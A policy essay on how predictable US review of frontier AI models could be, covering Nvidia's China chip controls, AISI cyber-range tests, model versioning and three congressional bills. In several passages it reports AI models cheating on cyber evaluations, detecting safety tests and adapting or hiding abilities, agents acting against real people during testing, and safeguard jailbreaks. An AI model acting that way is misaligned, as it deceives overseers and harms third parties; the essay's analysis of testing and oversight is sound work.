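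Nvidia could not forecast its own chip sales to China. In August it told investors to assume no revenue from AI processor sales to Chinese data centres in the next quarter. It then sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips there (Deccan Chronicle, 2026, *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval*). By mid-November it had stopped shipping them, and it again left such sales out of its forecast (Betz, 2026, *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*).

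The speed of the American decisions seems to have depended partly on who was pushing for them. Three people told the technology news site The Information that Kessler had pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster (*U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*). Some approvals went ahead over other agencies' objections, according to *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official* (Stanciuc, 2026). Nvidia benefited, but a company can't count on fast approvals that depend on one official's priorities.

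### The position in December 2026

The policy then moved back towards restriction. On 16 November the Commerce Department released an interim final rule, which can take effect before the agency has considered public comments. Stuttaford (2026), in *Nvidia*, welcomed the rule as overdue and said it was meant to make it harder for Chinese companies to use American chips remotely or obtain smuggled ones. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, called it the first policy response to the scandal involving Nvidia's Jensen Huang.

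Congress was also on track to pass three export-control bills within days, all of which were in the House's final version of the annual defence bill by 9 December, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026). Lawmakers had been trying to add them since at least July, a plan that Beijing denounced (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Support had grown after lawmakers questioned Huang about the diversion of advanced chips to China. A year earlier, Nvidia, with White House support, had persuaded Congress to remove a similar measure from that year's defence bill.

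One of the three, the AI Overwatch Act, would ban sales to China of chips as capable as Nvidia's Blackwell for at least 18 months. Sales of the H200, the generation before Blackwell, would still need case-by-case approval, according to Faisal (2026) in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*.

The ban would be the stricter policy but easier to plan around. Nvidia could assume that it would sell no Blackwell chips in China for a year and a half and offer its factory capacity to other customers. For the H200, it would still have to guess how many licences officials would grant and whether Beijing would honour them.

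### Lost sales and lost predictability

In 2024, Matteo Crosignani of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and colleagues studied American companies whose Chinese customers had come under US export controls. These suppliers lost a total of about $130 billion in market value, and their bank borrowing, profits and employment fell. They became more likely to stop dealing with Chinese customers, and the researchers found no sign that they made up for this by moving their supply chains to the United States or friendly countries.

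These losses combine the effect of losing a large customer with the effect of investors' fear that officials will restrict more customers later. Either one lowers a supplier's share price and may lead a bank to lend it less. The study therefore can't show how much the suppliers would have lost under strict controls that never changed.

One of its findings does suggest that uncertainty mattered. Suppliers also cut ties with Chinese customers that the controls did not target. They may have expected the controls to extend to those customers. But the customers may have left first, because they doubted that American supplies would last or because their government wanted them to buy Chinese products.

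Nvidia's accounts allow a rough separation of the losses caused by the H20 restriction itself from those caused by the lack of notice. If the government had given a year's notice, Nvidia would still have lost the sales, but it could have avoided making most of the chips it wrote down.

| Cost reported by Nvidia | Amount | Would a year's notice have avoided it? |
|---|---|---|
| H20 stock and purchase commitments written down, quarter to April 2025 | $4.5 billion | Mostly |
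| H20 sales it could not complete in the same quarter | $2.5 billion | No |
| H20 sales it expected to lose in the following quarter | About $8 billion | No |
| H200 stock and purchase commitments written down, half-year to July 2026 | $0.4 billion | Probably not, since Beijing restricted the sales |

Advance notice matters so much because chipmakers commit money early. Nvidia warns investors that it has sometimes had to order supplies more than 12 months ahead and can't cancel some orders. Adding up the amounts in the table would overstate the damage, because some of the written-down chips would have been sold as part of the lost sales. Still, the surprise alone probably cost Nvidia several billion dollars. Lost sales soon cost it more, but a fully predictable ban would have caused those too.

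Nvidia kept growing despite this. It reported that revenue rose from $44.1 billion in the quarter when it lost H20 sales to China to $115.8 billion in the quarter to October 2026. Its commitments to buy supplies and manufacturing capacity more than doubled in one quarter of 2026, from $119 billion to $279 billion. Nvidia could keep investing because demand elsewhere was very high, and its $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China were only about 2% of revenue. A smaller chipmaker that depended on China would have had much more reason to delay investment.

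### Permits for chip factories

Building a chip factory can require a government review before construction, but the review covers the site's environmental effects, not the safety of the chips. The National Environmental Policy Act requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of their major actions. A privately financed factory often did not trigger this law, but a CHIPS Act grant could. The most detailed type of study took an average of four and a half years across all kinds of federal projects between 2010 and 2018.

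Congress removed the requirement for many chip projects in the Building Chips in America Act, which President Biden signed on 2 October 2024. A project qualified if construction began by the end of that year, if its federal support consisted only of loans or loan guarantees, or if grants covered no more than 10% of its cost. These tests are unusually easy to apply because a company can check its own construction date and budget without an official's judgment.

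There is little evidence that the exemption sped up construction. Several of the largest projects were already under way, so it could not have helped them start sooner. State law also still applied. Micron's planned factory near Syracuse went through a long environmental review under New York law, and the company broke ground only in January 2026, more than three years after announcing the project.

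Chip factories were taking longer to build well before the CHIPS Act. In 2021, John VerWey of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology found that the average time from the start of construction to production in the United States rose from 665 days in the 1990s to 918 days in the 2010s. Federal environmental review probably explains little of this increase, because many of the factories were privately financed and any review would normally have come before construction began. The exemption from review spared companies one source of delay and uncertainty, but nobody has shown how many months it saved.

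### What chip licensing suggests about an AI review

The chip industry has no safety review, but Nvidia's H20 chip shows that meeting a clear technical standard may not protect a company from later rule changes. An AI developer could spend hundreds of millions of dollars training a model to pass a published test and face the same problem if officials could change the test afterwards.

A grace period would limit the damage, but it would also delay the restriction's effect. If Nvidia had been allowed to sell its remaining H20s, China would have received more of the chips that officials wanted to keep from it. Officials who believed an AI model was about to help someone build a biological weapon would not want to wait either, so a grace period suits routine changes better than emergencies.

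A safety review may also be less erratic than chip licensing has been. Officials used the licences to raise money and bargain with China as well as to protect national security, and their priorities shifted with the trade negotiations. A reviewer that considered only catastrophic risks, as Anthropic proposes, would have fewer reasons to change its decisions.

But a statute alone would not provide that restraint. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 already governs export licensing, and it gives officials wide discretion over what to restrict and when. An equally broad AI law could leave developers about as exposed to rule changes as Nvidia was.

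## Whether safety tests for AI can be fixed in advance

A developer can plan around a review only if it can estimate, before paying for the final training run, whether the model will pass. For that, an examiner has to define the hazard, choose a measurement that gives roughly the same answer each time, set a threshold, and decide which later changes to the model require another review. Examiners can already do much of this for hacking but have made far less progress on some other dangers that worry AI developers.

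### What a hacking test has to specify

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, gives them hacking tasks and estimates how long a human expert would need for each one. It then calculates the task length at which a model's success rate drops below 80%. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports a figure of 16 minutes of expert work for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. A regulator could set a threshold for this kind of measure. A high score would count against the developer, because the test measures a dangerous ability.

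The score depends heavily on the settings. AISI limits each model to 2.5 million tokens per task (tokens are the small pieces of text a model reads and writes). Without the limit, recent models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate the score. Criminals would not follow the limit, so an examiner would have a good safety reason to raise it, and a developer that had planned for the old limit could then fail.

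Chance affects the result too. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview took over one of AISI's simulated company networks in 3 of 10 attempts. If its true success rate was 30%, it had a 17% chance of failing five attempts in a row (0.7⁵) but only a 3% chance of failing ten (0.7¹⁰). A standard therefore has to specify how many attempts the model gets and how many successes are too many. AISI has seen models cheat in all its cyber evaluations, so the standard also has to specify what happens when a model cheats. An examiner could write these rules in advance without much difficulty.

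The threshold is harder to fix in advance. OpenAI rates a model's hacking ability "Critical" if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that in August the company said it could not rule out that its unreleased Astra model had reached this level, and that it delayed the release. OpenAI had written the threshold and had full access to the model, but it learned of the problem only after building the model.

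Outside testers then got different results from GPT-6 Astra. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, found that the model could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. But the model broke into AISI's own hardened network in every run it completed. The results are consistent because the targets were different. Under a statute with a threshold like OpenAI's, though, an examiner's choice of target could decide whether a developer may sell its model.

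A precise score may also be a poor predictor of actual harm. The research group Epoch AI notes that some people doubted the alarm over Mythos Preview because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched it on a range of cyber benchmarks and no catastrophe followed GPT-5.5's launch.

### Hazards that are harder to measure

Examiners can let a model attack a simulated network, but they can't let it help someone make a real biological weapon, so they have to use substitutes, such as questions about laboratory work or harmless experiments that need similar skills. A model that answers the questions well may still give limited help to a novice who lacks materials and practical experience. By December 2025, models far surpassed PhD-level experts in aspects of biology and chemistry, according to MLex's *AI capabilities improving fast, models still vulnerable, UK testing agency says* (2025). The best models of that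 year would already have crossed an "expert level" threshold on tests like these, whether or not they made an attack more likely.

Only partial tests exist for loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they can't stop it. AISI has published benchmarks for whether AI agents can copy themselves and whether they can break out of the isolated computers used for testing. These benchmarks measure what a model can do, not whether or in what circumstances it would do it, and examiners have not agreed how to combine the two into a pass or a fail. Measures of how far AI speeds up AI research are also incomplete. METR, a research non-profit, tracks the length of software tasks that models can finish, but software is only one part of research.

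In a markup of OpenAI's blueprint for the Institute for Security and Technology, Khan's central objection is that two of the four dangers the blueprint covers, loss of control and recursive self-improvement, have no accepted measurement. Khan argues that a duty to monitor something the field cannot define "cannot bind anyone until the measurement exists". The blueprint would have CAISI develop the methods later. It also never defines "severe risk", although its duties to evaluate models and protect whistleblowers depend on that term. When the statute passed, developers might therefore not know what they had to show.

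Khan says that even cyber and biological capability lack agreed evaluation methods, but this is slightly overstated for cyber. In July, CAISI and AISI jointly assessed Kimi K3, a Chinese model, on a public test called ExploitBench and published the results with margins of error (NIST, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). Two governments can therefore agree on a measurement, although they did not set a passing score.

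The natural reply to Khan is that a review could begin with the hazards examiners can measure. In its blueprint, OpenAI asks Congress to add to CAISI's responsibilities gradually, and the June executive order covered only cyber capabilities. Khan accepts that a narrow mandate is, in principle, easier to administer. Developers would find a review limited to hacking much easier to predict than one that also required proof that the model could never escape control.

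But officials would still worry about the dangers left out, and OpenAI calls self-improving AI potentially "the most consequential frontier safety issue of the coming decade". If the review ignored it, a developer could pass and then face an improvised intervention over it. To deal with this, Congress could require developers only to publish what they know about hazards that have no agreed test, and let the examiner add a binding test after publishing a method and giving notice. Khan considers published disclosure the part of the blueprint closest to ready, since California's law and the developers' own reports provide templates.

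### How quickly hacking tests aged in 2026

AISI's simulated networks, which it calls cyber ranges, show how long a test can stay difficult for AI models. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network that AISI thought would take a person 20 hours. No model had completed it before April. By December, two models had solved the hardest range AISI had built, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

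| Reported in 2026 | Range | Model | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| May | Cooling Tower, which includes industrial equipment | A newer version of Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| December | Zero Energy, with strong defences and no planted way in | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

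*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI spent five months building and securing Zero Energy, a cyber test range, and that GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes. AISI's chief executive had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer". OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every attempt, so results on this range went from complete failure to complete success with no models in between.

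The range was easier than a real target because it had disabled safeguards, lacked some Windows protections and had no human defenders, and because a setup error gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended (Zorz, 2026, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*). These limits matter more for judging the danger to real companies than for judging how fast the test aged, because GPT-5.6 Sol failed on the same range.

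Public tests have also proved too easy for some AI systems. Gooding reports in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, the test that the two governments had used on Kimi K3. Constantin (2026) reports in *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests* that the co-founder of a security firm told Axios the firm's agents had beaten every public cyber benchmark within four weeks.

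It is hard to predict how long a test will stay difficult for new models. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks models could complete was doubling every 8 months, and by February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months. If a test used tasks eight times as long as the best current model could complete, models would catch up after three doublings, which would take 24 months at the November rate but about 14 at the February rate. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends.

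If every frontier model fails a test, officials can still learn that the models are dangerous, but they can't use the result to decide which ones to release. That decision then depends on the safeguards around each model, which are harder to test. AISI found ways past the safeguards of every model it had tested by December 2025, so a standard that required unbreakable safeguards would block all of those models. An examiner would instead have to decide how much time and skill an attacker should need to get past them.

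More realistic tests also bring risks. To match a real attacker's access, AISI gave AI agents internet access during one cyber evaluation, and some of them acted against real people and organisations. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and could resume most testing only around the start of October, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). If American law had required approval based on such tests and set no deadline, developers would have had to wait for the pause to end.

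### Why a pass may not settle the matter

Models now often detect when they are being tested. OpenAI says this of its newer models, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). A model that detects a test may behave better than it would with customers, or hide an ability. This makes a pass harder to interpret than a failure. A model that breaks into a network without cheating has shown it can do so, whereas one that doesn't may be incapable, unlucky or hiding the ability.

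The problem is worst in tests of how a model tends to behave, including most tests for loss of control. An examiner can make the test look more like ordinary use, but an agent may still find clues that it is being tested. In April, AISI reported that an agent isolated on its research platform had identified the institute by name and inferred who was operating it, despite measures to prevent this. If examiners respond by discounting good results, a developer can meet the published score and still not be sure of approval.

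A new attack can also invalidate a passing result after release. A safeguard test covers only the attacks that examiners know about at the time, so someone can discover a new one the next day on an unchanged model. The Amazon researchers' jailbreak of Fable 5 is the obvious example, and AISI's work suggests there will be others. In February, AISI described an automated technique that could defeat even the best-defended systems.

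### When a changed model needs a new review

Developers also keep changing their models. AISI's results in May came from a newer version of Mythos Preview, which solved The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and completed Cooling Tower, a range the April version had not finished. AISI concluded that later versions of the same model "can also meaningfully change our estimates of frontier capabilities". A law that required review only of models with a new name would not have covered the newer version.

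OpenAI's blueprint calls for clear thresholds for when a new version needs another evaluation but doesn't propose any. California's SB 53 requires a new report when a developer releases a "substantially modified version" of a frontier model, but leaves the phrase undefined.

Legislators could decide which changes to a model matter by counting the computing used for further training. Developers would know before they began training whether a change counted, but they could also make a model more dangerous without training it, by letting it work longer on each problem or connecting it to new tools. Legislators could instead list the changes that matter, such as weaker safeguards or new access to the internet, but they would need to update the list regularly.

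A third option is to look at the effect of the change. A developer could rerun a short test after every update and return to the examiner if the score rose by more than a set amount. This comes closest to measuring the danger, but random variation could trigger many unnecessary reviews. Suppose a model succeeds in 3 of 10 attempts at its first review, its true success rate is 30%, and the law requires a new review at 5 of 10. An update that left the true rate unchanged would still score 5 or more about 15% of the time. A developer that released such an update every week would have an almost even chance of at least one false alarm in four weeks.

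Running more attempts solves this. With 100 attempts and a trigger of 50, the same model would almost never set off a false alarm. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy cost $168, so 100 such runs would cost about $17,000, a trivial sum for a frontier developer.

The developer and the examiner could also use the first review to agree on future changes. Since 2022, American law has let the FDA approve a plan that describes the changes a medical device maker expects to make and how it will check them. The company can then make those changes without applying again. For an AI model, a plan might cover routine fixes and stronger safeguards but exclude further training on hacking or biology. A plan would help least when a model's abilities jump unexpectedly, which is also when a new review is most useful.

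### Keeping tests current without surprising developers

Developers could easily foresee a test written into a statute, but it could be useless within a year. Letting officials change the test at any time would keep it current but leave developers guessing again about what it would require. Khan points out that an "adaptive" institution is also a discretionary one, and that the firms with the most technical expertise can keep influencing it. Federal agencies normally have to publish a proposed binding rule, take comments and give reasons for the final version. This process protects companies from sudden changes, but it often takes a year or more, which is longer than the time between the first solution of The Last Ones and the defeat of Zero Energy.

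Congress could define the hazards and the level of danger that requires action in law, and have the examiner update the technical tests on a fixed schedule with a set period of notice. The choice of schedule matters. In the hypothetical schedules below, the examiner finishes each test when it gives notice, and the test stays in force until the next one replaces it.

| Time between revisions | Notice before each revision | How far ahead a developer always knows the test | Age of the test when replaced |
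|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 3 months | At least 3 months | 15 months |
| 6 months | 3 months | At least 3 months | 9 months |
| 3 months | 6 months | At least 6 months | 9 months |

A test revised every three months with six months' notice is nine months old when it is replaced. So is a test revised every six months with three months' notice, but the first schedule gives developers twice as much warning. Frequent revisions can therefore be predictable if the notice is long enough. However, they would take a lot of work. AISI, which has the biggest testing team of any government-backed AI body according to the UK government (2025), needed five months to build one range. Even nine months would have been too long to wait before replacing a test in 2026.

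The examiner could keep the tasks secret but publish the method, the computing budget, the passing score and any retired tests. A developer could use a retired test to estimate its chances of passing, much as device makers could use the FDA's published criteria. The estimate would be least reliable for a model with new abilities, and the FAA has the same difficulty with novel aircraft.

Fixing the tests in advance doesn't help if officials can reopen a pass whenever they like. A safe harbour, which legally protects a company that has met stated conditions, could guarantee that a model stays on the market for a year after passing, unless the developer misled the examiner or someone found a weakness above a published level of severity. The developer would get a fixed time to repair less serious weaknesses. OpenAI's blueprint rejects blanket safe harbours from liability for severe harms, and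 Khan notes that the law would have to specify whether compliance gives full protection or is only evidence of due care. Congress could separately protect developers from a sudden withdrawal while leaving injured people free to sue.

The strength of the protection would depend on how broad the exception for serious weaknesses was. If it covered any jailbreak that produced a working exploit, officials could have removed Fable from sale on the basis of the Amazon report alone. If it covered only weaknesses that gave attackers something they couldn't get from other models, Anthropic would have had a strong case for keeping Fable available. But officials would then have found it harder to act against a danger that several models shared.

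## Whether the bills would bind the reviewer

A published test protects a developer only if officials have to follow it. In early December 2026, Congress was considering three frontier AI bills. Each would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block a dangerous model. They differ in how much they leave to officials' judgement and in how soon developers would know the rules.

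### The three bills

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July with two more sponsors from each party. Restrepo (2026) reports in *The FRONTIER Act Explained* that the bill went to two House committees and that four of the six sponsors sit on one of them. Trahan's autumn revision did not carry Obernolte's name, though Hashim and colleagues report that the two were still talking. The July version would have overridden some state safety laws, but none of the three current bills would override stronger state laws.

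Two Democrats, Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, and one Republican, Celeste Maloy, announced an outline of the SAFE AI Act (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). They released a discussion draft on 2 December, according to Targeted News Service, which republishes press releases. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act the next day. This Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so the sponsors will almost certainly have to start again in the next one, which Democrats will control.

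The table's FRONTIER column follows the July text, and Trahan's revision may differ on some points. "Not reported" means that neither Hashim and colleagues nor the SAFE sponsors' November statement covers the point.

| | FRONTIER (July text) | SAFE AI draft | MONITOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations, with heavier duties for bigger companies | Frontier developers; threshold not reported | Developers of advanced models; threshold not reported |
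| Who tests | The developer, plus a licensed private auditor for the largest companies | Government evaluators inside the companies | Licensed private auditors |
| Standard | For the largest companies, a model's expected benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk | Safety standards set by the government | Not reported |
| Can officials block a release? | Only by emergency order | Yes, if the model seems unacceptably dangerous | Yes, every advanced model needs approval |
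| Deadline, and what happens if officials miss it | None, because developers don't wait for approval | Not reported | Not reported |
| Reasons and appeal | Written finding, hearing and court review | "Due process" promised; details not reported | Not reported |
| Emergency powers | Orders lasting 45 days, then 90 days, renewable | Halting orders from the Commerce Secretary | Not reported |
| Start dates | Emergency orders apparently on enactment; safety frameworks after a year; outside assessments within a year of the first auditor's licence | Emergency orders almost at once; most other measures after 18 months | Not reported |

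The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would give developers the firmest release dates, because they would publish a report on a new model by its release day and would not have to wait for an answer. The biggest companies, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would also need an auditor's assessment at least every six months. After a critical assessment, the company would have 14 days to describe its response, and the auditor would then have seven days to judge that response. But the bill would fine a company only for failing to hire an auditor or cooperate with it. A poor assessment would not in itself bring a fine or stop sales.

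The Foundation for American Innovation likes FRONTIER's design because the Commerce Department would step in only over an imminent catastrophic risk. Hashim and colleagues rate the bill as the least prescriptive of the three because it has no binding federal safety standards. Both are describing how little officials would decide before a release, which is also why release dates would be predictable.

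Under MONITOR, a model's release date would depend on an approval. Officials held up three models in June, but the bill would make every advanced model wait. Hashim and colleagues therefore understate the change when they say the bill would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach. So does the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, which described the clearance of GPT-5.6 as formalising government approval of releases. Hashim and colleagues mention no deadline for the approval. If the bill has none, a slow reviewer could keep a model off the market indefinitely, whereas OpenAI's blueprint, as Khan explains, would let the developer go ahead.

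SAFE would give officials the widest discretion. Besides blocking releases, CAISI could make companies set and obey "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on what goes into developing a model. A developer that had ordered two years' supply of chips might then have to use fewer of them for training. It could still use the rest to serve customers, but the uncertainty would affect its investment as well as its release dates.

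Jacobs describes SAFE as "built to adapt as the technology changes", and Maloy says it gives companies "clear rules". Those aims conflict unless the law also limits how fast the rules can change. FRONTIER sets such a limit for its coverage thresholds. Officials could raise them but not lower them, and any change would take effect at least 180 days after publication. A small company could therefore be sure that no new regulation would bring it under the law, though it could still be covered if it grew.

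Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that a bipartisan Senate bill was also close to introduction in September. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the draft would override state AI laws and place a duty of care on AI companies. A duty of care usually means that a court decides after an accident whether the company was careful enough, and that decision is hard to predict.

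In October, Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, published six principles for AI governance. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026) covers other harms from AI as well as catastrophic ones. A reviewer responsible for all of these harms would have more grounds to object to a model.

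### Emergency powers that arrive before the standards

Hashim and colleagues say SAFE's biggest problem is timing. The Commerce Secretary could halt a model almost immediately, but most of the other measures would start 18 months later. Hashim and colleagues are concerned about safety, but the gap would also make planning harder.

During those 18 months, officials would have an emergency power to stop models but no finished standards for using it. The sponsors say the power is for models that pose "a serious and immediate danger", but a developer could not check a model against that phrase. The officials would also have few milder options. An examiner with a full set of powers could ask for another test or a better safeguard, but one that could only order a halt might do so over lesser worries, or threaten to in private talks like those of June.

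A developer that releases a model every four months would release four in the 18 months before the standards applied. If each model had a hypothetical 5% chance of an emergency order, the chance of at least one order would be about 19% (1 − 0.95⁴). The standards might also be out of date by the time they took effect. At the rate AISI estimated in February, the length of hacking tasks that models can complete would grow about 14-fold in those 18 months.

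FRONTIER has a similar gap, though Hashim and colleagues criticise only SAFE for it. Officials would have 180 days to write the rules for licensing auditors. The biggest developers would have up to a year from the first suitable licence to hire one, so the gap could also last about 18 months if officials meet their deadline. The main difference is that FRONTIER defines the danger in the law itself. Officials could issue an emergency order only if there were a present or impending catastrophic risk, defined by the same thresholds for deaths, injuries and damage as in California's SB 53. A developer would still have to guess how officials would estimate that risk, but it would know how serious the harm had to be.

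Delaying the emergency power until the standards were ready would close the gap but leave the public less protected in the meantime. Congress could instead apply the procedural limits from the first day. Officials can write down their reasons, let an order expire after a fixed period and defend it in court without a finished hacking test.

The interim period would be less predictable than the 2026 arrangement if officials could use either a halting order or an export-control letter, because developers could then face two kinds of sudden intervention. Developers would be better off, even before the standards were in place, if the new order replaced the letter and came with reasons and a time limit.

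### Why a promise of stable rules has to be credible

A government has a reason to promise lenient rules before companies invest and a temptation to tighten them afterwards. Suppose a developer spends 100 on training a model that will earn 130, and the government promises a review that will cost 10. The developer expects a profit of 20. Once it has spent the 100, officials could demand safeguards costing 70. The developer would still comply, because earning 60 is better than earning nothing, but it would lose 40 overall. A developer that foresees this will train the model only if it thinks the chance of a broken promise is below one in three.

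In *The Institutional Foundations of Regulatory Commitment* (1994), the economists Brian Levy and Pablo Spiller studied this problem by comparing telephone regulation in Argentina, Chile, Jamaica, the Philippines and the United Kingdom. A telephone company can't move its network elsewhere if the government later forces its prices down, so it invests only if it trusts the government not to. Levy and Spiller found that a country needs three things to earn that trust: limits on what the regulator may decide, obstacles to changing those limits, and institutions such as courts that enforce both. The best way to provide them varied by country. In Jamaica, a governing party could easily change an ordinary law, so a detailed licence that courts would enforce as a contract reassured investors more than a law did.

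AI developers are somewhat less exposed to broken government promises than telephone companies are, because a frontier model may earn back its cost in months, while a telephone network takes decades. If officials broke a promise, the developer could hold back its next model within the year, and the government would soon feel the loss. But even a quick reversal can cost a company billions of dollars, as happened with the H20 chip.

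Officials may also have a good reason to break a promise about AI, such as discovering that a model is dangerous. By contrast, a telephone regulator that cuts prices after the network is built has usually learned nothing new about telephones. Rules that bind officials to their promises can protect dangerous models as well as safe ones. In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argued that the bill might make it legally harder to prevent a dangerous release than it is today.

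### Statutes, regulations and written reasons

Repealing a statute takes both houses of Congress and normally the president's signature, so a statute is harder to undo than an executive order. But officials can still rewrite any standards that the statute leaves to them.

FRONTIER would require every regulation under the Act to go through notice and comment, the usual process of publishing a proposed rule and taking comments on it. That would give developers warning of most changes, although federal law lets an agency skip the process for good cause, such as an emergency.

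New regulations might not last long. Under the Congressional Review Act, Congress can overturn a recent regulation by simple majorities if the president agrees, and the agency then can't issue a similar one without new legislation. Congress mostly does this soon after a change of president. If SAFE became law in June 2027, its main measures would start in December 2028, a month before a new president takes office, so any standards that officials finished shortly before then would be easy to repeal.

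FRONTIER also does not fully protect developers if officials are late. A large developer would have to publish a safety framework within a year of enactment, and officials would have to set minimum requirements for these frameworks within 180 days. If officials missed their deadline by more than six months, developers would have to publish their frameworks before the requirements existed. The bill handles outside assessments better, because developers would not need one until a licensed auditor had room to take on a client.

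Written reasons would have helped most in June, when neither Anthropic's customers nor its rivals could tell what had made Fable unacceptable. Under FRONTIER, a final emergency order would have to state the facts behind it, the main reasons for it and the conditions for lifting it. If the developer could fix the problem, the order would also have to describe the fix.

These requirements have two weaknesses. First, an initial order would need only a "preliminary basis" and could last 45 days, according to the Office of Representative Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). The controls on Fable lasted 18 days, so under FRONTIER they could have ended before officials owed anyone a full explanation. Second, officials would have to include a technical assessment only if the Commerce Secretary had already published testing methods for that kind of danger, so a Secretary who wanted more freedom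 could avoid publishing any.

### How FRONTIER would have applied to Fable

The Amazon report alone probably would not have justified an emergency order against Fable under FRONTIER. Officials would have had to find that the model's help with software vulnerabilities created an imminent risk of deaths or damage on the scale the bill requires. Nothing they made public in June came close to showing this, though they may have had secret evidence.

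Anthropic's main defence was that other models could do the same things, and the House text is unclear about whether that would count. For help with weapons, including cyber weapons, the definition of catastrophic risk covers only assistance "that is not publicly available". Anthropic could have argued that its rivals' models made the assistance publicly available. But a separate exception for public information applies only if the information comes from a source other than a general-purpose AI model. A court might infer from that exception that Congress did not want to excuse a developer because another model offers the same help.

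The clause that makes FRONTIER's procedure the only route for federal restrictions also has a gap. According to Trahan's summary, the clause applies to restrictions "on imminent-catastrophic-risk grounds". Commerce justified the June letter by citing the risk that foreign military intelligence would obtain the models. If officials gave that reason again, they could argue that the clause did not apply and that they could still use export controls. To close the gap, Congress would have to bar officials from using export law to withdraw a model from general sale, whatever their reason. That would be a much bigger concession for officials who worry about China.

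### Prompt review by a court

Under FRONTIER, a developer could ask for a fast administrative hearing, where the Commerce Secretary would have to justify the order. It could also challenge the order in the federal district court in Washington and then in the appeals court there. This would be a change from June, because the Export Control Reform Act exempts export decisions from notice and comment and from the usual court review. Companies can still bring some claims under that Act, such as constitutional ones, but judges have less room to examine whether officials had good evidence.

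Court review may come too late to save a product launch. A FRONTIER order would apply as soon as officials served it and stay in force unless suspended. A 45-day initial order followed by a 90-day final order could last 135 days, and officials could renew the final order if they made a new finding. A developer that won its case on day 100 would already have lost much of the model's commercial life. ARI's proposal is stricter on officials because they would have to go to court within 72 hours to keep an order in force.

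Judges also tend to accept the government's view on national security, especially when the evidence is classified. The main benefit of court review may therefore be that it gives officials a reason to check their evidence before they issue an order they expect to defend in court.

### Who the reviewer answers to

On 8 November, PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026) carried an Associated Press report that officials at CAISI had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The AP's sources said this raised concerns about the centre's independence. The president can already direct the Commerce Department, so the arrangement may not have changed who makes the final decision. But an informal reporting line makes it harder for a developer to know whose objections matter. Senators had already complained about this in August, when they asked in the Office of Senator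 Gillibrand's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026) which officials decided on releases and named seven bodies that might be involved.

Congress's standard way to insulate a regulator from the White House was to create a commission whose members the president could dismiss only for reasons such as neglect or misconduct. The Supreme Court upheld this for the Federal Trade Commission in 1935. In June 2026 the Court ended such protection for agency officials in *Trump v. Slaughter*, a case about a member of that commission whom President Trump had dismissed. The Court had earlier treated the Federal Reserve as a special case because of its unusual structure and history, but a new AI regulator would have no such history.

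FRONTIER did not provide for this kind of independence. The Secretary of Commerce would appoint the new Under Secretary for AI Security, who would write the rules and license the auditors. The Secretary would have to consult the Under Secretary before issuing an emergency order but would not need the Under Secretary's agreement. A Secretary under pressure from the White House could therefore halt a model the government's experts considered safe, or leave a dangerous one on sale.

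Private auditors would be somewhat independent of the White House, which can't dismiss them or easily ask them to report to it. But Commerce would control their licences, and one ground for revoking a licence is that new technology has made the auditor's methods obsolete. AI changes so fast that officials could apply that ground to almost any auditor.

Congress can still make political pressure more visible by requiring the examiners to record their technical findings before the Secretary decides, and the Secretary to explain any departure from them. The FDA's history suggests that procedure can help but has limits. Drug companies could mostly rely on the agency's reviews when making plans until the turmoil of 2025, even though presidents have always been able to dismiss its commissioner.

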